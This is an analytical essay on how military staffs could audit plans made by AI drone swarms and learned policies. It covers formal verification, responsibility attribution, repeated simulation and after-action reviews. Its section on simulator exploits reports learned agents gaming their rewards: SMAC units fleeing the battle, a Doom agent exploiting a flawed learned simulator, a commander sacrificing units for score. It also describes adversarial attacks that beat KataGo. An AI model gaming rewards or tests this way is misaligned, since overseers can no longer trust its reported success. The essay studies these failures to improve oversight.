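The officer also needs to know when each drone received its information. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) describes robots that each look around, calculate a move and make it at their own pace. Other robots may move before one has finished this process, so it may act on an outdated view. For example, a drone might fly into a valley that another drone entered two seconds earlier. This looks like a mistake on a map of the whole swarm, even though the drone chose well given what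 it had last observed.

Reports to the supervisor can have gaps even when the radio works. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* that an autonomous system may reduce communication by sending an update only when its progress differs noticeably from the last report. If a swarm reports every ten percentage points, a supervisor who last received "40% searched" can't tell whether the figure is now 41% or 49%.

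Displays simplify the situation further. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists alignment, grouping and coverage as measures that help people follow a swarm. These are sensible measures to show someone who can't watch a hundred drones, but a display of 95% coverage doesn't show why the other 5% was missed. It might be random gaps or the one valley where the aircrew came down.

Damaged robots can mislead an auditor more than destroyed ones. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes research on one swarm in which a robot's partial failure caused more trouble than its total failure. Audits could have a similar problem. The staff will eventually notice that a destroyed drone has stopped transmitting, but a drone with a broken camera and a working radio might keep marking ground as searched, and its log would look normal.

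With unlimited time, a staff could collect every surviving log, put the entries in order and work out what each drone had received before each turn. But it could not restore the lost entries. More storage on each drone would help only if someone recovered the drone.

### Behaviour that no rule describes

Even with complete logs, a staff would still have to explain the swarm's behaviour as a group. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) notes that engineers program a swarm robot by robot but want a particular behaviour from the whole, and that they often get it by trial and error. They may therefore know that a rule works without knowing why. An officer who asks why the drones keep 50 metres apart might learn only that spacings of 40 and 60 metres did worse in tests.

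Rules can also look right and still fail. The alpha algorithm is a well-known method for keeping a swarm together by radio. Each robot moves forward while enough others are in range. If it loses contact, it turns around until it regains contact, then makes a random 90-degree turn and carries on. It seems that a lost robot would always find its way back.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) describes a failure with three robots on a small grid that wraps around at the edges. Two robots set off east and the third sets off west. The third loses contact and turns around, but all three are now travelling east at the same speed, so it stays two squares behind the others forever. Every robot has followed its rules correctly, and an officer who read those rules could easily have approved them.

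Explanations of single decisions might not reveal this kind of fault. The lost robot could truthfully report at every step that it was moving forward because it had no contact. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of using swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that explanations alone may not reveal emergent behaviour or how the robots coordinated. Longo recommends linking explanations to records of the data, software versions and mission events.

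Given enough time, a staff could trace what the rules lead to, as in the example of the three robots. This would help a lot in judging whether the plan is sound, but the staff still wouldn't find a reason for a choice that no part of the program made, such as searching the north end of the valley first.

### Can software check every possibility?

If each of 20 robots can be in one of ten states, such as searching, returning or charging, the swarm has $10^{20}$ possible combinations of states. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all, and adding one more robot would increase that to about 32,000 years.

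Model checking covers all the possibilities without listing them. An engineer writes a model of the robots and their surroundings, including every state they can be in and every move they can make. The engineer then states a property in formal logic, for example that every robot will keep regaining contact with the others, however long the mission lasts. Software checks whether the property holds for every sequence of moves the model allows. If the check finishes, its result is a proof about all of those sequences, whereas a simulation covers only the ones that happen to come up.

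This method can handle very large numbers of states. In their tests of the alpha algorithm, Kouvaros and Lomuscio found 423 states with one robot, 177,243 with three and about $2.76 \times 10^{34}$ with five. The software checked the five-robot version in just over three minutes because it describes huge sets of states with compact formulas, but it couldn't finish the seven-robot version in the time allowed. Computers and checking software have improved since 2015, so the limit may be higher today, but the number of combinations still multiplies with each added robot.

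A proof for one size of swarm may not hold for another. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also from 2015, give the example of a simple rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails when an eleventh joins. This matters in practice because swarms lose robots, and a staff that has checked a plan for 20 drones may have only 17 a few hours later.

Researchers have therefore looked for proofs that cover swarms of every size. One approach is to find a cutoff, a number of robots beyond which adding more can't change the answer. For the alpha algorithm, the software took about nine minutes to establish that the cutoff was three. Because the algorithm fails with three robots, it fails with any larger number. The proof applies to a five-by-five grid and robots that don't avoid collisions.

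The second paper gives a method for finding an emergence threshold, a swarm size at and above which a behaviour appears. For the kind of swarm the paper models, the method always finds a threshold if one exists. In *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio apply related methods to the rules by which robots reach a consensus, also for swarms of any size.

These results are impressive because a few minutes of computing answers a question about infinitely many swarms. But not every swarm has a cutoff, and the search for one may never end. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also say that the conditions in their first paper fit only a small fraction of possible swarms.

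Verifying a swarm's behavior for every possible swarm size is undecidable in general, which means that no method can give a correct yes-or-no answer in every case, even with unlimited time. Sangnier and colleagues proved a similar result for a fixed number of very simple robots on a ring of any size. These robots have no memory and can't send messages, yet no method can always determine whether they will reach a given arrangement.

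A swarm's course of action is hard to audit, roughly, because the gaps between robots on a large enough ring can store numbers, so the robots' moves can imitate a computer program. Nobody can write a method that works out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

Small changes to the question can make it decidable. A safety property requires that the robots never reach a bad arrangement, such as a collision. Sangnier and colleagues found a method that can always decide whether such a property holds if the robots look and move in step. If each robot moves at its own pace, as real drones mostly do, the problem is undecidable again, except for certain kinds of algorithm.

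Checking swarms that make random choices, for any number of robots, is also undecidable in general, as Lomuscio and Pirovano noted in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022). They offered a procedure that gives an answer in some cases, and used it on examples including robots foraging for food and a jammed radio channel.

Undecidability is a bigger problem for someone certifying a swarm design than for a staff. The staff knows it has 20 drones and a map of fixed size. If it can describe the mission with a finite model, then with unlimited time it could in principle check the plan for every swarm size from 20 drones down to one.

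The model would then be the weak point. A proof covers only what the engineer put into the model, and the swarms above are modelled on small grids without wind, hills or an opponent. According to *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, it is also unclear how best to combine a proof about each robot with a proof about the team, because the two often need different methods.

### Which robots made the difference?

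After a search succeeds or fails, a staff will want to know which drones were responsible. The obvious test, rerunning the mission in simulation without one drone and comparing the results, misses any contribution that another drone duplicates. If two drones both flew over the missing boat, removing either one still leaves the other to find it, so both get zero credit. This is a serious flaw for swarms, because designers build them so that robots can replace one another.

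The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids the flaw. Imagine that the robots join the mission one at a time, and each gets credit for the improvement when it joins. A robot's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains. In the boat example, whichever drone joins first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average. The formula for robot $i$ is

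$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ robots, $S$ is a group that doesn't include robot $i$, and $v(S)$ is the result $S$ would achieve. The bracket is the improvement when robot $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before robot $i$.

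An exact calculation needs the result for every possible group. With 20 robots there are $2^{20}$ groups, or 1,048,576. If the staff simulates each group 100 times to average out luck, at one second per run, the job takes more than three years on one computer. A thousand computers could finish in about 29 hours, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow for a decision during a mission.

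Sampling takes much less computation. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, estimate Shapley values from randomly chosen groups, running each group with and without the robot in question. With 1,000 groups per robot, 20 robots would need 40,000 runs, or about 11 hours at the same speed. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which is about teams of software agents, not robots, calls the full calculation intractable and goes back to removing one agent at a time. This can bring back the problem of the two drones and the boat.

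Even with faster computers, a staff would still have to decide what to compare each robot with. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example with two self-driving vehicles on a snowy road. Neither brakes at a junction, and they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

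Mu and Najib compare what each vehicle did with the best it could have done. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the second had braked, it would have been 0.6, and if only the first had, 0.2. The vehicles' shares of responsibility are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24$$

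The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that neither vehicle could have avoided. Both vehicles did the same thing, but the first gets far more of the blame because it was more likely to have stopped. That seems fair, but the result depends on what each vehicle is compared with. Heuillet and colleagues considered three stand-ins for a missing robot: one that does nothing, one that acts at random, and one that takes the actions of another robot on the team. A drone that looks valuable compared with a random stand-in could look useless compared with a competent one.

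Work on explaining how groups of agents behave still has far to go. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) presents a recent tool that combines Shapley values with a measure of emergence and a summary in plain English. It took less than a second on average for each of four simulated tasks. In one task, two predators chased prey, and the team did better when one predator moved at random. A staff would want to know if a robot was making its own team worse, but the tests involved only two or three agents following simple policies, and Weinberg leaves groups of ten or more to future work.

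The tool's measure of emergence also looks unreliable. It subtracts the sum of the agents' separate scores from the team's score, then divides by the larger of the two. Weinberg reports positive emergence in two tasks, but the team's score was negative in both. Dividing by a negative number reverses the sign, so under the published formula a positive result in these tasks would mean the team did worse than its members did separately. Unless the software used a different formula, an officer reading the plain-English summary would wrongly conclude that the agents did better as a team.

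Even with unlimited time to calculate them exactly, Shapley values would give an auditor only part of the explanation. They are averages over many missions, and Heuillet and colleagues stress that they can't be used to explain a single run or a particular action. A staff could learn that drone 7 usually adds a lot to a search, but not why it turned back at 14:10.

### Tactics without stated reasons

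A learned policy adds a different problem, because officers can't easily tell its clever tactics from its bad ones. Officers check a colleague's plan by looking for anything unusual. This works fairly well because the colleague had similar training, so an odd choice is often a mistake or has a reason the colleague can give. A learned policy is instead trained to choose whatever scores well in its simulator, which may or may not resemble what an officer would do.

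Officers might therefore reject a good plan, such as one of GhostPlay's random-looking searches, because it looks strange. They might also accept a bad plan that looks normal, such as a neat search in parallel strips whose spacing suits the simulated camera but not the real one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a staff reviews 100 plans, of which 80 are sound, and rejects every plan that looks odd. If colleagues wrote the plans, perhaps five of the sound ones and 15 of the unsound ones look odd, so the staff accepts 80 plans, of which 6% are unsound. If a learned policy produced the plans, perhaps 30 of the sound ones and ten of the unsound ones look odd, so the staff accepts 60 plans, of which 17% are unsound. In the second case, the staff rejects 30 sound plans and does only slightly better than the 20% it would get by accepting every plan.

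No one seems to have published a measurement of how often officers make either mistake with a swarm's tactics, so the real numbers could be better or worse than these. Officers would presumably improve with practice, as they learned which odd tactics tend to work.

With more time, a staff could test the policy in many conditions and get a good idea of when it works. It could also look for patterns, such as the drones always avoiding ridges in strong wind. But the staff would be inferring this rule from the drones' behavior, and the drones might be responding to something that usually comes with strong wind, such as cloud shadows in the camera image. The rule would then fail on a windy day with clear skies.

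### A plan that changes after approval

A swarm can change its plan after a staff has audited it thoroughly. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots in Military Operations*, describe a squad of robots guarding a building under a chief robot. The chief receives the mission from a person, assigns tasks, collects reports, and continually revises the plan. These revisions make the squad useful when a robot breaks down or a door turns out to be locked, but they also mean that the plan the person reviewed may last only a few minutes.

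A simple model shows how quickly this happens. If changes come at random, once every $\tau$ minutes on average, the probability that a plan is still the same after an audit of $T$ minutes is

$$P = e^{-T/\tau}$$

When a swarm changes its plan every five minutes on average, the plan has only a 14% chance of staying the same throughout a ten-minute audit. That chance rises to 82% for a one-minute audit, but a shorter audit is likely to miss more.

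This is the only problem that extra time makes worse. A staff could order the swarm to wait during the audit, which does little harm before launch. In flight, the drones would drain their batteries while they waited, and the missing aircrew would have to wait too.

Explanations go out of date in the same way. One expert in Naiseh and colleagues' survey suggested that it might be better not to show operators an explanation that no longer matches the swarm's state. That would prevent some mistakes, but it would leave operators without an explanation when the swarm was changing fastest.

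The staff could instead approve the limits on the swarm and its method for dividing tasks, as with the auction. That approval would still apply if the plan changed. But the staff would have to judge every plan the method might produce, and there would again be too many combinations.

### Are human subordinates any easier to audit?

Human decisions are opaque too, since a commander can't inspect a lieutenant's brain and the lieutenant's own account of a decision may be wrong. Large military decisions also involve many people who each have only part of the information. Longo cites Merel Ekelhof's research on how armed forces select and attack targets, which found that no single person has full control at any point. Longo concludes that swarms extend an existing way of dividing responsibility.

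A staff never gets a complete explanation of its own members' plans, so it would be unreasonable to reject a swarm for failing to provide one. But that doesn't mean a staff can audit a swarm as well as it can a platoon. Officers check subordinates largely by asking them questions, and some of those questions don't work on a swarm.

| What the officer wants to know | A lieutenant | A swarm |
|---|---|---|
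| Is the order clear? | Can repeat it in their own words, including its purpose. | Can return the task as stored, which may leave out the purpose. |
| Why search the north end first? | Can give a reason, though perhaps not the whole one. | May have no such decision anywhere in its program. |
| What could go wrong? | Can name a danger that nobody else has thought of. | Can give only the kinds of warning its designers built in. |
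| What would happen in fog? | Can only predict their own behaviour. | The staff can run the same software in simulated fog. |
| What happened at 14:10? | May misremember. | The staff can replay the log, if it survived. |

The lieutenant does better in the first three rows, mainly because officers and subordinates share a language and an understanding of the mission. Young and Kott give the example of a person telling a robot squad to watch a shed in the back. The robots' map might not show a shed, or they might not have made a map yet. Modern AI models are much better at recognising a shed from a description. They can also answer an officer's questions in fluent English, but their answers may not match how the swarm reached its plan.

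The machine has a large advantage in the last two rows. A staff can put the same software through a thousand versions of a mission, changing only the fog, and record what it does each time. A lieutenant who repeated an exercise would remember the first attempt. If every drone runs the same program, tests of one copy also reveal a good deal about the others, whereas every lieutenant is different. A lieutenant might also leave an embarrassing mistake out of a report to protect his or her career, but the software's log will include it unless the designers failed to have it recorded.

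These strengths would probably help answer some of the questions in Naiseh and colleagues' survey. One expert wanted to know what would happen if a group of robots did one task rather than another. A lieutenant could offer an opinion, but a staff with the swarm's software and a good simulator could test it.

Subordinates can also raise problems that the officer didn't think to ask about. A lieutenant who finds the valley full of smoke can radio back that the plan no longer makes sense, even if nobody mentioned smoke in the briefing. A swarm whose designers thought only of fog might search the whole valley, find nothing and report it clear.

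## Can repeated simulation take the place of an audit?

A staff that can't find out why a swarm chose a plan can still find out how often the plan works by simulating it thousands of times with different weather, breakdowns and opponent's moves. Doctors prescribe some medicines on similar grounds, because trials showed that the drugs worked before anyone knew how.

RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025), an enthusiastic opinion piece by a military officer, describes a platform at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that plays out thousands of variations, whereas a commander would traditionally ask for three plans. The article offers no evidence that the resulting plans are better. But simulations can run this quickly, and Goecks and colleagues trained one of their artificial commanders on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours.

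Repeated simulation gives up on explaining the reasons for a plan, which is half of an audit, to better assess the other half, whether the plan is sound. That could be a good trade if the count of failures is reliable.

### What a thousand clean runs show

Suppose a plan fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

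$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no failures have been seen. If a system completes n test runs without failing, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, a staff can therefore put the rate below about 0.3%. To put it below one in 10,000, the staff would need about 30,000 clean runs. Goecks and colleagues tested each trained commander in 100 runs, so even a perfect record would have ruled out only failure rates above about 3%.

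Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Staff should also ask how thoroughly a simulation tests for failures, because one that lets drones fly through one another will never record a collision.

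The 0.3% also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If ten of the 1,000 runs had fog, and all ten went well, the failure rate in fog could still be as high as 26%. This uncertainty matters a lot if the aircrew goes missing on a foggy day, or if an opponent can wait for fog.

Choosing a plan by its test results can also make its failure rate look lower than it is. Suppose software drafts 300 plans, each of which fails one time in 20, and runs each plan 100 times. On average, about two of the plans will have a clean record by luck, and the software will put them at the top of its list. The staff would then conclude that the failure rate was below 3%, when it was 5%. They can avoid this error with little extra computing by running the chosen plan again with new random numbers and counting only the new runs.

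### Plans that exploit the simulator

More runs don't help if the simulator is wrong. In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, the artificial commander found a flaw that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. The researchers report that developers often miss such exploits during training and discover them only when they study the agent's behaviour afterwards.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from the researchers involved. One comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in a computer game in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. The units learned to run out of the area where the agents controlled them, and the game's built-in software then took over and did the fighting. The scores rose, and the researchers thought the teams were learning to fight.

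The researchers noticed this as soon as they watched the units move. A staff might miss a similar problem in a swarm. If the simulated radios reach 10% too far, a policy may learn to spread the drones slightly too widely, which would look like good flying.

Simulators built with machine learning add a further risk. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom and learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs. The trick depended on errors in the imitation, so it did not work in the real game.

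Testing the plan in a second simulator, built by a different team, would catch many of these exploits, but not those that rely on an assumption both teams made. Goecks and colleagues also see a benefit in such exploits, because a learning agent that finds a flaw shows the developers what to fix.

### Plans tuned to one opponent

A plan can also have an excellent record because it always faced the same enemy. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) used two standard methods to train teams of agents in simulated combat. The teams won almost every battle against the opponent they had trained with, but did far worse when that opponent changed its strategy. Training against several opponents helped only a little, with teams winning about 60% of battles against strategies they had seen and roughly 20% against new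 ones. Kim and colleagues' own method, which rewards agents for moves that shape the opponent's later response, did better against new strategies.

The opponent in a test may also be much weaker than its label suggests. SMAC's designers said that the game's AI controlled the enemy at the "very difficult" level. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a simpler version of SMAC, reports that switching between difficulty levels left the results identical to at least the tenth decimal place. It concludes that the AI never gave any orders. The enemy units just followed one scripted command to advance and attack. Staff who hear that a plan beat a "very difficult" opponent 1,000 times should ask what the opponent did.

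Developers often have a program play against copies of itself, so that the opponent improves too, but the results can hide a weakness against other opponents. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), a program's win rate against opponents that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6% as training continued, and the decline did not show in its results against itself. Mixing in other opponents raised the average win rate to 77.1%. Schuety and Will's evolved search rules could have a similar weakness.

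Robots can also become tuned to their teammates. In one simple game in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), agents lost 34.2% of their reward when paired with a partner from a separate but identical training run. They showed no such loss in games that needed no coordination. A swarm that replaces lost drones with an ally's might therefore do worse than either country would expect from its own tests.

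### How amateurs' tricks beat superhuman Go programs

The best-known example of an excellent average record hiding a serious weakness comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

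The attacker lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo did not detect the danger, and it lost 72% of games even when it had time to examine ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

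- KataGo's developer added examples of the trap to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but further training brought the attacker's win rate back up to 92%.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat every earlier attacker, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting.
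- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. It fell for the same trap.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the research team's own summary, reports that one attacker beat a defended version of KataGo in 65% of games at one search setting, but in only 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. The attackers could also consult a copy of KataGo's network as often as they liked, which a military opponent usually couldn't do. An opponent might get such access by capturing a drone, though, and access to the exact program isn't always necessary, because Wang and colleagues' attack worked on other Go programs without further training.

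These results are a few years old and concern particular programs, but the lesson for testing still holds. The rule of three assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, and an intelligent opponent will try to make them differ. A staff would learn more from a team that spent a week training an opponent to defeat the plan than from another 10,000 runs against the usual opponent. If the team failed, the staff would at least know how much effort the plan had withstood.

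### What the model and the score leave out

Tests leave out some conditions, such as the weather effects that the organisers of DASH 3 had to add by hand. A plan can also pass because of a condition that nobody noticed. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that produced a steady signal. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, but it was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

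The size of the force matters too. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning works in small combat simulations but often performs poorly when scaled up. It also reports that learned agents had not yet surpassed human or hand-coded ones in combat simulations for wargaming, which seems to conflict with Goecks and colleagues' success. The most likely explanation is that they succeeded in one fairly small scenario. A thousand error-free runs with eight drones are therefore weak evidence of how eighty drones would behave.

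Simulation results also depend on how success is scored. In one of Goecks and colleagues' simulations, the artificial commander gained ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost ten for each of its own. Trading one unit for another therefore scored zero, the same as avoiding the fight, though a human commander might see a large difference between the two. The researchers acknowledge that their learned policies would sacrifice units for a higher final score. They added penalties for losses but found these hard to balance against the other goals.

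In SMAC, the developers rewarded teams for damaging enemies and their energy shields, which grow back. The teams learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. Similarly, a search swarm that earned a point for every sighting could keep circling one survivor to earn more points.

Staff can reduce this problem by asking for several results, such as the time taken, drones lost and ground left unsearched, instead of one score. But if nobody thinks to count flights over villages, the plan can have a perfect record even if it makes too many of them in every run.

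### When software is the umpire

Formulas can't answer many of the questions in a wargame, such as whether a government would accept an apology, so a staff that wants to play the game 1,000 times will probably need an AI umpire. Human umpires once faced a similar choice between rules and judgement. Early Prussian wargames used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow.

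In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) compared these approaches using AI umpires. The study used 378 logged player actions from nine games about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The players' actions followed a script, and Epstein calls the exercise a test bed, not a professional wargame. The games were also not about swarms.

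For each action, the umpire set a target number and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the original die rolls and changed only the umpire. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could choose its own target, set it at 12, so the same action failed.

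Epstein then had the same AI umpires rule on the same actions again.

| Who sets the target | Outcomes that changed on a second run |
|---|---|
| The rulebook alone | None, because the rule always gives the same answer |
| An AI that adjusts the rulebook's number | 3% (Anthropic's Opus 5), 6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| An AI that chooses freely | 16% (Opus 5), 14% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The old practice of requiring the umpire to follow a rulebook made the AIs much more consistent. Two other borrowed practices didn't help. Epstein set up a panel of four AIs, expecting wide disagreement among them to identify the fragile rulings, but it didn't. The panel's members could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

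A success rate can hide changes in individual outcomes. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes rose by only eight because the changes went in both directions. One of the exercise's published findings was based on 15 rulings, and it appeared at a different rate each time an AI umpire ruled again.

The study had no correct answers to compare the rulebook with, so it doesn't show that the rulebook was right. The rulebook gave actions an average 74% chance of success, while the players had claimed only 58.5%. A consistent umpire may be too generous every time, and a weak plan could then pass 1,000 games in a row.

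### Why models of swarm combat are hard to validate

Engineers usually verify that a simulation's code does what its designers intended, then validate the model by comparing it with the real world. For military simulations, that means comparing results with past battles, exercises and equipment trials, and asking experts whether the results look plausible. An organisation may then approve the simulation for a particular use, such as training pilots, but that approval wouldn't make it suitable for choosing between search plans.

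A simulation can pass the first step and still be badly wrong. *On the Evaluation of Military Simulations* (Golling, Koch and colleagues, 2020) proposes criteria for assessing such software and defines correctness as giving the right results, with the necessary precision, "as defined in the conceptual model". Under this definition, a simulation without hills counts as correct if its conceptual model has no hills. Formal verification has the same limit.

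Golling and colleagues note that developers can use historical data or, where data are incomplete or missing, invent a scenario. For large swarm battles, they mostly have to invent one. Goecks and colleagues faced this problem even with conventional forces. They took weapon ranges from public sources but estimated how much damage each unit could inflict and survive, aiming for a fight that would challenge both sides. This is a sensible way to train a program, but because the developers chose the balance of forces, the win rate is poor evidence about a real battle.

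Repeated simulation hides the large uncertainty that a small trial leaves. Suppose engineers fly a drone over a hidden dummy 20 times and its camera detects the dummy 16 times. The best estimate of the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. If a plan sends two drones over every spot, and their chances of detection are independent, that interval implies that both will fail to detect a missing person between 0.3% and 19% of the time. A simulation that assumes an 80% detection rate will put this figure at 4%, and a million runs will make the 4% look very precise.

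Testing group behaviour requires even more data, because a flight by 100 drones tests the battery design 100 times but the swarm's behaviour only once. After 30 flights without a failure, the swarm's failure rate could still be almost 10%.

Modellers can still publish a prediction before each live trial and check it against the result. They can also rerun the simulation with detection rates of 56% and 94%. If the same plan wins both times, the staff can choose between the plans without knowing the exact rate.

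### Are human plans tested any better?

Staffs approve human plans on far less evidence than this. An officer's plan might go through one or two wargames, far too few to put a useful limit on its failure rate. The officers who check it may also share its author's blind spots. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) argues that most senior planners probably think alike because they have had the same training and similar careers, and that a learning agent could suggest options they would miss. If so, approval from five officers is much weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be.

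This is a good reason to simulate human plans more often, but not to treat both kinds of plan alike, because 1,000 clean runs are better evidence for an officer's plan than for a learned policy's. The officer didn't write the plan by trying millions of moves in the simulator, so an error in the simulator may help or hurt it more or less by chance. But training pushes a policy towards any error that raises its score. Testing the policy in a simulator it has never trained in removes much of this difference.

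Simulation should count for more than a staff's judgement when the question is narrow and engineers have measured the important inputs. If experienced officers think 20 drones can search a bay in three hours, and a simulation using tested battery and speed data gives five, the staff should plan for five, because people are bad at adding up hundreds of small delays. The case is stronger if a second simulator gives the same result and a team has tried and failed to break the plan.

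The staff's judgement should count for more when it concerns something the model or the score leaves out. An officer who knows that a ridge blocks radio signals should overrule 10,000 successful runs on a flat map. The staff's judgement should also count for more in deciding whether finding the crew an hour sooner is worth the risk of a drone falling on a village.

The staff often won't know which case it is in. It might dislike a plan that did very well in simulation without being able to say why. The most useful next step is probably to watch a few successful runs from start to finish, since that is how the SMAC researchers discovered that their teams had left the battle.

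## Do explanations, logs and after-action reviews help people find the errors?

Watching a replay was enough to expose the SMAC units' trick, but most errors in a swarm's plan will be harder to see. If the drones avoid a valley because the software overestimated the wind there, the replay will show only drones searching somewhere else.

Researchers have tried to help people check decisions more closely by giving them a procedure to follow, a precise statement of the plan, an assistant to question, or an explanation with each recommendation. None of the experiments below used a swarm. Most used a single program that played a game or gave advice, so it's uncertain how well the results would hold for a plan that twenty drones worked out together.

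### After-action reviews of a game-playing program

The US Army devised the after-action review in the 1970s to give soldiers feedback after training. A leader asks the group what should have happened, what did happen, why, and how to improve. In *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (2020), Mai, Khanna and colleagues at Oregon State University adapted this procedure for one person assessing an AI agent.

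The agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Each side buys troops every round, and the troops march towards the opponent's base and fight without further orders. To choose a purchase, the agent predicts how the opponent will respond and what the battlefield will look like afterwards. It does the same for the following round, then estimates its chance of winning from each possible result. A tree diagram shows these predictions, so a person can compare them with the game's rules.

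Eleven students who knew this kind of game but had never taken a class in AI went through one match, mostly in steps of three rounds. At each step they said what they expected, watched the rounds, described what had happened and suggested why. They then studied the diagram and said whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them. Only one said the procedure hadn't helped. But several seemed certain that the agent was following a long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead. An officer could easily make the same mistake with a swarm that follows neighbour rules, and see a strategy in flight paths that were never planned.

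That study had no comparison group. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran a controlled test with 65 people who had played similar games but had no training in AI. Everyone watched the same agent lose the same game, saw the same diagrams, and looked for problems in its reasoning at two points in the match. The diagrams contained ten bugs. In one, the agent predicted two new units from a building that can make only one per round. In another, it predicted almost certain victory after one purchase and almost certain defeat after a very similar one.

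The 33 people in the review group also had to say why the agent acted as it did and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label each problem. The other 32 people searched however they liked.

| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
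| Share of reports that identified a real bug | 18% | 12% |

Both groups had the same explanation, but the group that also used the review found almost three times as large a share of the bugs, and its reports were more accurate. Khanna and colleagues also say that reviewers were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference look bigger than the shares in the table do.

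Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the bugs, despite some advantages that a staff wouldn't have. They knew in advance that the agent would lose and that their job was to find out what was wrong. Khanna and colleagues had enlarged some of the bugs because people in early trials rarely found the natural ones. They had also cut the diagrams down to a small part of the agent's reasoning that contained all ten bugs. The review group also spent significantly longer on the task, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

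More reviewers might help, since the Army's original procedure is for a team. If five people each had an independent 23% chance of finding a bug, the chance that at least one of them would find it is

$$1 - 0.77^5 \approx 0.73$$

In practice, the figure would be lower, because a bug that is hard for one person to spot is usually hard for the others too. The five would also submit up to 54 reports that didn't identify a bug, and someone would have to check them all.

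The procedure works best when the software makes predictions that people can test. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues compared two types of explanation and found that the type based on the agent's model of the game let people prove some of the agent's predictions wrong. A central planner for a swarm could similarly predict when each drone will finish its route and how much battery it will have left. A swarm whose drones only follow rules for reacting to their neighbours makes no predictions, so a reviewer would have little to compare with the flight paths.

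### Can people check a plan written in logic?

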